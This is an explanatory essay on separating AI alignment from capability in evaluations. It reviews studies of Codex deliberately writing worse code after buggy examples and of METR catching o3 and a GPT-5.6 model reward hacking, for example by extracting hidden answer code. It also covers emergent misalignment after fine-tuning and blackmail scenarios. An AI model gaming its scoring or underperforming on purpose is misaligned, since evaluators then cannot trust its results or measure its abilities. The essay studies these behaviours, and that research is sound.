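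The experiment used 158 short programming problems, each with a description and automatic tests. For 30 of them, the researchers wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as a loop that stops one step too early. They then gave Codex each of the 158 problems either without examples, after three other problems with correct solutions, or after three with buggy solutions. In some runs, they also told Codex to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs.

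Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the correct ones, and the gap was wider for larger models. The instruction helped a little but didn't close the gap. Even with no examples, Codex wrote significantly worse code than it did after correct ones. Its performance after correct examples showed that it could do better, so Chen and colleagues concluded that it was misaligned.

"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" considers another explanation, that the buggy examples were so unusual that they disrupted Codex and left it temporarily incapable of writing good code. The paper describes this as unlikely to matter much, because Codex's training data contains plenty of similar mistakes. The wider gap in larger models also fits the paper's interpretation, since a better text predictor should be better at detecting that the code so far is careless.

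The weaker part of the argument is the claim that Codex could tell what the user wanted. The researchers assumed it would be easy to fine-tune the model to detect the instruction to write correct code, but they don't report a test of this in the appendix.

Evaluators can ask newer models whether their actions match what the user wanted. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests in which OpenAI's o3 exploited flaws in the scoring of programming tasks instead of solving them. When METR asked o3 whether one such plan adhered to the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. This is much better evidence for the condition that Chen and colleagues had to assume. But on some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its actions were what the user wanted, so in those cases it could have exploited the scoring because it honestly misread the task.

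METR also tried adding instructions to one task and ran each wording 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and the model still planned to exploit the scoring in most runs. The extra sentence had helped Codex slightly more, though the two tests are too different to compare closely.

### The limits of elicitation

The Codex definition resembles a criterion in Leike's essay, under which a system is capable if it could do the intended task, and aligned if it does the task as well as it could. A failure is therefore always a problem of capability, alignment or both.

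The difficulty is in the word "could". As *What is the alignment problem?* points out, it is generally very hard to prove that a system could do something that it doesn't do. Leike's example is a customer service representative who doesn't answer a question. The representative may not know the answer, or the employer may have forbidden them to give it, and the caller can't tell which. (In the second case, the representative is serving someone else's intention perfectly well, as a commenter on the essay noticed about most of Leike's examples.)

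Elicitation can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, because a better prompt might have succeeded. *The Elicitation Game* notes that researchers have repeatedly discovered abilities in models after their release, sometimes long after. The paper compares elicitation techniques on models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. Because the ability is known to be there, the comparison shows which techniques uncover it.

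The best elicited result is therefore a lower bound on capability. In the example with 100 tasks, suppose someone later finds a prompt that raises the top row from 85 to 95. By Leike's criterion, ten failures would then count as alignment failures instead of capability failures, even though neither the model nor its behaviour with ordinary users has changed. An evaluator should report 15 as the maximum number of failures that could be due to inability, and treat any figure for misalignment under this criterion as a minimum.

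Elicitation can also go too far and give the model an ability it didn't have before, as may happen when an evaluator fine-tunes it on thousands of worked solutions. Chen and colleagues tried to exclude this by requiring techniques that bring out an existing ability instead of adding a new one, but there is no sharp line between the two kinds of technique.

Some cases remain unclear even when evaluators read everything the model wrote. One of METR's tasks allowed only a small set of operations, and models often used forbidden ones. METR left the task out of its list of examples because it couldn't tell whether the models had learned to break the rule for a higher score or had just forgotten it.

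### Finding out which task the user means

Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, tried to measure how closely the task a model thinks it has been given matches what the user intends, separately from how well the model does the task. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the whole state. Here, the hidden part is what the user wants. They tested 14 models in three settings: shopping for a product, professional work from the GDPval benchmark, and command-line work from Terminal-Bench.

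Each test began with a full specification, which the assistant didn't see. A second language model played the user and revealed the specification gradually:

1. The simulated user made a request at one of three levels of detail. For a toy excavator, the vaguest was "I need something to keep him busy".
2. The assistant could ask questions for up to 15 turns or commit to a task at any point.
3. After each turn, in a separate conversation, the assistant ranked 15 candidate tasks from most to least likely. One was the user's real task and the other 14 were variants of it.
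4. The assistant succeeded if the real task was at the top of its ranking when it committed.

In the shopping tests, the variants were real products from the same search. In the other settings, a language model changed details such as the size of a deposit in a property deal. The assistant never carried out the task, so a lack of skill at the work couldn't directly lower its score. Random guessing would succeed 6.7% of the time, and for the two work settings, the researchers confirmed that a ranking made without any conversation did no better.

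These are the average success rates for the 14 models:

| Setting | Vaguest request | Moderate | Most concrete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 22.0% | 24.3% | 27.9% |
| GDPval | 27.6% | 38.7% | 88.0% |
| Terminal-Bench | 32.2% | 41.5% | 78.1% |

The study's headline result, that models recover the intended task only 22–32% of the time, comes from the vaguest requests. In the two work settings, most of the difficulty disappears when the user starts with a concrete request. Much of it remains in shopping, probably because even the concrete requests describe a need that all of the similar candidate products could meet.

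The models differed greatly in how long they asked questions before committing. With the vaguest requests, GPT-5.4 committed within about two turns in every setting, while the smallest Qwen3.5 model took between six and nine. Asking more questions didn't guarantee a better result, and the Qwen model identified the right product only 16% of the time.

Fifty people each took the assistant's place in one shopping conversation. They identified the right product 48% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the best model and about 25% for the median model. These figures cover only the most concrete requests and five products, so the 48% is not comparable with the 22–32%. The people's 11-point lead over the best model has a standard error of about 9 points and could easily be chance, but their lead over the median model is more convincing. Results also varied widely by product. Several models found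 the right dog treats every time, which people did only two times in three, but almost no model ever found the right travel mug.

Dai and colleagues then gave the models the people's conversations and asked them to rank the products. The median success rate rose to 49.5%, and eight models did better than the people who had asked the questions. The models were therefore good enough at drawing conclusions from a conversation but weak at asking questions that brought out the necessary information.

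### How much of this is general capability?

The shopping results are evidence that stronger models aren't always better at working out what users want, so the new test may add information that existing tests don't provide. All 14 models scored between 81% and 88% when they received a full specification, but they differed widely in how highly they ranked the real task after a vague request. Their averages ran from 0.28 to 0.81, on a scale where 1 is the top of the list and 0 is the bottom.

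In the other two settings, the models also differed in capability, so Dai and colleagues divided the variance in these average ranks between models:

| Setting | Share explained by capability | Share explained by a separate component |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 43% | 39% |
| Terminal-Bench | 50% | 39% |

Capability clearly matters, but so does a separate component. The evidence for this component is weaker on GDPval than on Terminal-Bench. Its estimate fell below zero in 5.5% of random resamples of the GDPval data, just over the usual 5% limit, compared with 1.7% for Terminal-Bench. Models that did well in one setting also tended to do well in the others, even after the researchers statistically removed the effect of capability. This suggests that the component is a lasting trait of a model and not just noise.

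Fourteen models are a small sample, though, and eight of them come from two families. The capability scores for GDPval and Terminal-Bench came from a public leaderboard, while the researchers ran the conversations themselves with the models' reasoning turned off or set as low as possible. If the leaderboard used other settings, that difference could account for some of the separate component.

The success rates also depend on the simulated user. When the researchers removed the part of the simulator that lets the user's wishes develop gradually, the models' scores rose. Simulated and real users gave similar results, at 42.0% and 40.9%, but only for concrete requests, because real people who bring a product they have already bought can't pretend not to know what they want.

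### Is guessing an intention a capability?

Dai and colleagues call their measure "task alignment", but under Christiano's definition most of these failures would count as incompetence. An assistant that chooses the wrong toy may be trying hard to please the customer. Asking good questions also looks like a skill, and training improves it. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train the smallest Qwen3.5 model on shopping conversations, and its success rate rose from 15.2% to 23.6%. The share of conversations in which it was confidently wrong fell by more, from 53% to 19%.

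But a model may have this skill and not use it. In the study, GPT-5.4 was instructed to ask for clarification instead of making assumptions, yet it still committed almost immediately when the request was vague. In the comparison with real users, whose requests were more concrete, it continued for 10 to 12 turns on average. Its early commitment is therefore hard to explain as an inability to keep asking.

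Leike's criterion can settle some of these cases if we apply it to the model's guess about the user's intention instead of to the task. The evaluator has to find out whether the model could have identified that intention, for example by asking the model what the user probably wants or what it would need to know first.

| Can the model do the fully specified task? | Can it identify the intention when asked? | Does it do what the user wants? | Most likely problem |
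|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | No | Capability at the task |
| Yes | No | No | Capability at understanding the user |
| Yes | Yes | No | Alignment |

The toy excavator usually belongs in the second row, and o3's exploits in the third. The deleted desktop could be in either. If the assistant would have answered that the user wants to keep the files, deleting them was more than a misunderstanding, though it could still have been a careless mistake. As with any elicitation, a "yes" is stronger evidence than a "no", and either answer is weak evidence if the model has a reason to answer falsely.

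This makes reward match harder to apply to instructions in language. The gap between the user's intention and the model's interpretation depends on the model's abilities, unlike the distance between R* and R̂, and usually shrinks as those abilities improve. An evaluator who measures only this gap can't assume that a model with a better score has a better motive.

### One model with three capability scores

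The separation can also fail when misbehaviour distorts a measurement of capability. METR's main measure of capability is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model should succeed half the time.

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it caught cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depends on how METR scores these attempts:

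| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. Values above 270 hours are also far beyond the range its tasks can measure reliably.

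Counting the attempts as successes measures how well the model satisfies the scoring program, while counting them as failures measures how often it does the task as METR intended. Under the second method, a model that could solve a task honestly but cheats instead looks incapable of it. Neither method shows whether the model could have solved those tasks honestly, which is what "capable" means in the Codex definition. If it could have solved some of them, its honest time horizon is between the lowest and highest figures.

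Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative. It would also make the model look more capable than it is if it cheats mostly on tasks that it can't solve. A better test would be to close the loopholes and run the same tasks again, as long as the model didn't find new loopholes.

METR believes prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats. A change in wording could therefore alter the measured time horizon even if the model's abilities stayed the same.

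The scoring decision also affects the model's ranking. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of Opus 4.6. METR had to rely on other evidence, including the long-term trend and benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, to conclude that the model's abilities in software and research were probably not far beyond those of its best competitors.

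## Comparing language models: whether alignment scores measure more than capability

Training on human feedback makes it hard to separate alignment from capability. Researchers developed it to make models do what people want, and it also made them much more useful. Other methods have had both effects. In a 2018 proposal from OpenAI, two AI systems debate a question to help a person judge the answer, and the debates also made image classification more accurate.

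Some people conclude that the distinction between capability and alignment is too unclear to be useful. If an aligned system does what its users intend, and the users of a chess program intend it to win, then every improvement in its play makes it both more capable and better aligned. Even extra computing power would count as progress on alignment, because it helped GPT-4 give answers closer to what users want than GPT-3's.

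One way to separate alignment from capability is to define alignment by what a system is trying to do, as Christiano does. A faster chip helps a system do whatever it was already trying to do, so it adds capability without improving alignment. Demand for useful systems doesn't guarantee aligned ones either, because a company could make money from a very competent AI that cared about no one's welfare, as long as the company could control it.

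Another reply is that alignment and capability are properties of AI systems, and a single piece of research can affect both. Swimming improves strength and endurance, but a doctor can still measure them separately. Most capability research also tries to improve average performance, while alignment researchers tend to worry most about a system's worst behaviour, which may be very rare.

These replies support the distinction in principle, but developers' published scores might still not reflect it. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) considered verbal arguments on both sides unreliable and proposed checking how closely safety scores correlate with general capability across many models.

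### Safety tests that follow capability

Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and combined them by principal component analysis. The first component, the weighted sum of test scores on which the models differ most, accounted for 70.8% of the variance. They used each model's value on this component as its capability score, and calculated the rank correlation between capability scores and scores on various safety tests.

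Two of these tests measured alignment with human preferences. MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to 80 questions, had a correlation of 0.79 with capability. Chatbot Arena, in which people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, had a correlation of 0.62. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Some of the best base models, which hadn't had the usual chat training, beat many chat models on MT-Bench. According to *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post about the same study, around half of all the safety tests were highly correlated with capability.

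Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for misrepresenting such capability gains as progress on safety. They also call many of the distinctions between alignment and capability "distinctions without a difference", but their evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena measure how good a model's answers are, so a capable model should do well on them even if it would cheat or deceive in other situations. The models they tested also ranged from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B. Very weak models do badly at almost everything, so the correlations might be lower among models of similar ability.

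A low correlation with capability doesn't prove that a test is good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. Random scores wouldn't correlate with capability either.

### Removing the part that capability predicts

An evaluator can also subtract from each alignment score the part that capability predicts. Suppose five models take two capability tests and an honesty test, all scored out of 100.

| Model | Science | Coding | Capability composite | Honesty | Predicted honesty | Remainder |
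|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 | −1.06 | 60 | 47.5 | +12.5 |
| B | 50 | 20 | −1.06 | 40 | 47.5 | −7.5 |
| C | 60 | 40 | 0 | 50 | 60 | −10 |
| D | 70 | 60 | 1.06 | 80 | 72.5 | +7.5 |
| E | 80 | 50 | 1.06 | 70 | 72.5 | −2.5 |

The calculation has four steps:

1. Standardise each capability test by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that both tests count equally. Model A gets −1.41 for science and −0.71 for coding.
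2. Average each model's standardised scores to get its capability composite, which is −1.06 for A.
3. Fit a straight line that predicts honesty from the composite. Here it is 60 + 11.8 × composite.
4. Subtract the prediction from the actual honesty score.

Capability predicts 62.5% of the variance in honesty, and the remainders contain the other 37.5%. Model A is more honest than expected for its capability, and model E is slightly less honest than expected. The remainders are useful for studying what the test measures, but someone who needs an honest model should look at the original scores, because E still gives honest answers more often than A.

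An evaluator can't tell from one honesty test whether the remainders reflect a lasting trait or noise, so they need a second alignment test. Suppose the models score 55, 35, 60, 70 and 80 for not cheating on programming tasks. Removing the effect of capability in the same way leaves remainders of +10, −10, 0, −5 and +5. The original scores on the two tests have a correlation of 0.84, which falls to 0.49 for the remainders. Capability therefore explains some of the agreement between the two tests, but perhaps not all of it.

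A permutation test shows that chance could easily produce a correlation of 0.49. Of the 120 ways to shuffle the second set of remainders among the five models, 26 (22%) give a correlation at least that high. With so few models, the result is very weak evidence.

### What else the remainder can contain

Real comparisons often have only a few more models than this. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models on several safety tests for AI agents. Among seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless behaviour in records of agents' actions tended to be worse at avoiding harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. This apparent trade-off disappeared with 18 models, where the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

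Related models make the problem worse. Ten versions of one model may share training data and safety training, so they provide much less evidence than ten unrelated models. An evaluator can allow for this by resampling whole developers or model families. Wang and colleagues did this for their strongest result after removing capability, a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm, which tests harmful agent tasks, and a test of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). The 95% interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97. This is decent evidence that the two tests share something beyond the measured capability, but not that they measure safety in general, because both measure willingness to help with harm.

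Adjusting for the composite also leaves some effects of capability in the scores. Suppose that honesty and cheating scores both depended entirely on true capability, but the composite captured only 80% of its variance. The other 20% would still affect both scores, and their residuals would correlate perfectly. An evaluator could easily mistake this correlation for evidence of a general alignment trait. Wang and colleagues built their composite from two tests of knowledge, MMLU and GPQA, which measure little of a model's skill with tools.

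AgentHarm's safety score is 1 minus the proportion of each harmful task that the agent completes, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails gets the same credit as one that refuses. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest score in the comparison, 0.89, but it is a small model and may have failed at some of the tasks instead of refusing them.

More capable models can also do worse on safety tests. In fictional scenarios that gave models an incentive to blackmail someone or leak information, the correlation between capability and safe behavior was −0.44. Averaging these tests with ones on which more capable models do better could hide two strong links with capability.

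A test's name is a poor guide to what its scores mean once capability is removed from them. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models from 31 families on 56 tests. Tests of the same safety concept often ranked the models differently. BBQ-accuracy, which companies often report as their only measure of bias, ranked them more like reasoning tests than like other bias tests. In some cases, tests with the same format agreed more closely than tests of the same concept, so a factor that remains after capability is removed could partly reflect how the tests are scored.

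### Thirteen OpenAI models

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) applied the regression to 13 OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.5. Its 33 alignment tests covered deception, reward hacking, sycophancy, factual accuracy and other behaviour. Its capability composite averaged standardised scores on science questions (GPQA), competition mathematics (HMMT) and software engineering (SWE-bench Verified).

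The researchers measured what the alignment tests had in common before and after removing the effect of capability from the scores. To estimate the range expected by chance, they shuffled each test's scores among the models 10,000 times.

| Measure | Before | After | Range expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance in the first component | 28.2% | 28.8% | 15.3% to 20.8% |
| Average correlation between two tests | 0.107 | 0.063 | about −0.02 to 0.03 |
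| Average correlation between a test and a prediction from the other tests | 0.288 | 0.165 | about −0.10 to 0.10 |

All three measures stay above the range expected by chance, so the alignment tests have something in common that these capability tests don't predict. Dai and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about working out what users want.

After the regression, Jagadeesh and colleagues rescaled the remainders on every test to the same variance, so the 28.8% in the top row is a share of what was left. It would stay high even if capability had explained most of the original scores, so it doesn't show that capability is irrelevant. The other two measures fell by about two fifths, which means a good part of what the tests had in common was related to capability. The average correlation was also low to begin with, which makes it hard to justify a single "alignment score" for these models.

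Models that went through similar training could get similar scores on many tests for reasons that have little to do with alignment. Shuffling can't rule out this alternative to a general alignment trait because it treats the models as unrelated, but they all come from one company and include close relatives such as GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to this set of models. The first component may also still partly reflect capability, since it remained linked to factual accuracy after the adjustment, and factual accuracy depends partly on knowledge.

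A training experiment in the same paper gives better evidence because it compares closely matched models. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained one model by reinforcement learning on its usual data. They trained another the same way, but replaced 5% of the data with conversations in which they rewarded traits such as honesty, openness to correction and caution about risks. The second model did better on 44 of 53 separate alignment and safety tests, and scored 9.1 percentage points higher on average across all 53.

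Its capability rose too, from 71.5% to 76.2% on GPQA and from 23.4% to 30.5% on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test. Jagadeesh and colleagues present this as evidence that the training did not reduce capability. But the greater capability could have produced part of the improvement in alignment.

Another model, trained on the same conversations but rewarded for general helpfulness and following instructions, didn't improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the model trained on the beneficial traits improved on seven. The choice of reward therefore mattered. However, the paper's table of capability results leaves out the model trained for helpfulness, so we can't tell whether the two models also differed in capability.

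Refusals could also explain higher alignment scores, because a model can avoid bad answers by answering less often. The model trained on beneficial traits refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. On requests that neither model refused, the beneficial-trait model still scored higher on 19 of 20 tests, so refusing more often doesn't explain all of the improvement.

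### Misaligned, or just damaged?

The opposite problem arises when training makes a model behave worse. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. But fine-tuning can also make a model less capable, and it may give bad answers for that reason instead.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a benchmark called EMERGE that measures both effects. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, hallucination and abuse. They left out test questions on the same subject as the training data. For each kind of behaviour, they calculated

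shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceives 20% of the time before fine-tuning and 60% afterwards, the shift is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. A shift of 1 means the model now always misbehaves.

They measured capability on science questions, mathematics problems and instructions that a program can check. If the average score falls by more than 5 percentage points while misalignment rises, they flag the result as possibly due to lost capability. Two models crossed that line on average:

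| Model | Average shift towards misalignment | Change in capability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 |

One of the two Gemma models lost almost 6 points of capability and the other gained slightly, but their misalignment rose by nearly the same amount. Misalignment can therefore rise without a loss of capability.

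Ministral's result is harder to interpret because it had both the largest loss of capability and the largest shift. Across the averages for all eight models, the correlation between the change in capability and the shift is −0.66, which suggests that damage explains much of the shift. Without Ministral, the correlation is only −0.24, which shows how much one model can affect the result in such a small set.

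A model that has lost knowledge should make more factual errors, but it has no obvious reason to become abusive. Ministral's shift was 0.73 for hallucination and 0.64 for both abuse and dangerous content, so lost knowledge is unlikely to explain the whole change. But the model could have become worse at recognising harmful requests, which would also be a loss of capability.

For 12 of the 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the same prompts with good answers. Misalignment barely changed in these control models, so fine-tuning itself wasn't the cause. But the controls can't fully separate bad intentions from lost ability, because wrong answers may teach a model to be wrong as well as harmful.

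Domingues and colleagues conclude that lost capability doesn't seem to explain the shifts, but they don't rule it out for behaviour such as hallucination, where the judge compares answers with the facts. They also trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so the results might change with another run. The 5-point threshold works best as a warning. Crossing it doesn't show that lost capability caused the misbehaviour, and a smaller loss could still affect some answers.

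### Looking for the disposition inside a model

All these studies infer a disposition from test scores. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for one in the internal activity of a single model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. He gave the model the same response twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as careful. Only the description of the speaker changed, so the difference in activity reflected how the model represented the speaker.

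Nadaf repeated this for four unrelated subjects and found that the differences lay in similar directions. Together these directions form what he calls a persona subspace, a small part of the space of possible activity. He then tested whether it causes misalignment:

- Adding the persona directions to the original model's activity made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned, while a random direction of the same strength had no effect.
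- Blocking the subspace throughout fine-tuning on bad advice cut misaligned answers on other subjects from 27.7% to none. Blocking a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%.

These are strong results for this model, because Nadaf identified the subspace before any harmful fine-tuning. But blocking the subspace also stopped the model from learning the bad advice in the training data. Its score for giving that advice fell from 0.902 to 0, although Nadaf had required it to stay within 5 percentage points.

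Nadaf measured the trained behaviour with the same alignment ratings he used for misalignment on other subjects, so anything that made all the answers more aligned would lower both. He also ran no general capability tests on the model with the blocked subspace, so the loss of the trained behaviour doesn't show that the model became worse at science or programming.

In another experiment, Nadaf tried to separate a model's disposition to misbehave from its ability to portray a bad character, which it needs to write a convincing villain. He took the directions associated with the disposition, removed the part related to portrayal, and deleted what remained from the model. If the two were separable, misalignment should have fallen much more than the ability to portray a bad character, but that ability fell slightly more. The selectivity score was −0.23, with an interval that included zero. The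 test found no separation, but it was one of his statistically weaker ones and does not prove that none exists.

In a further experiment, preventing fine-tuning from changing a related set of directions in the model's weights made misaligned answers less likely, but it also lowered a measure of the model's ability to portray a capable bad character from 9.31 to 3.50. The same restriction on random directions left this ability almost unchanged.

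This doesn't contradict the results from OpenAI's models or EMERGE, because "capability" means different things in these studies. Jagadeesh and colleagues asked whether science, mathematics and programming scores predict how models differ on alignment tests. Domingues and colleagues asked whether lost competence explains why a fine-tuned model behaves worse. Nadaf asked whether a model can lose a bad disposition but keep the ability to represent it. Two actors may be equally good at playing murderers but differ greatly in how dangerous they are, even if each uses the same parts of the brain to imagine violence and to plan it.

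The findings would conflict if blocking the persona subspace also lowered the model's scores in science, mathematics and programming. Running those tests on Nadaf's blocked model, and on the version with a random subspace blocked, would test this directly.
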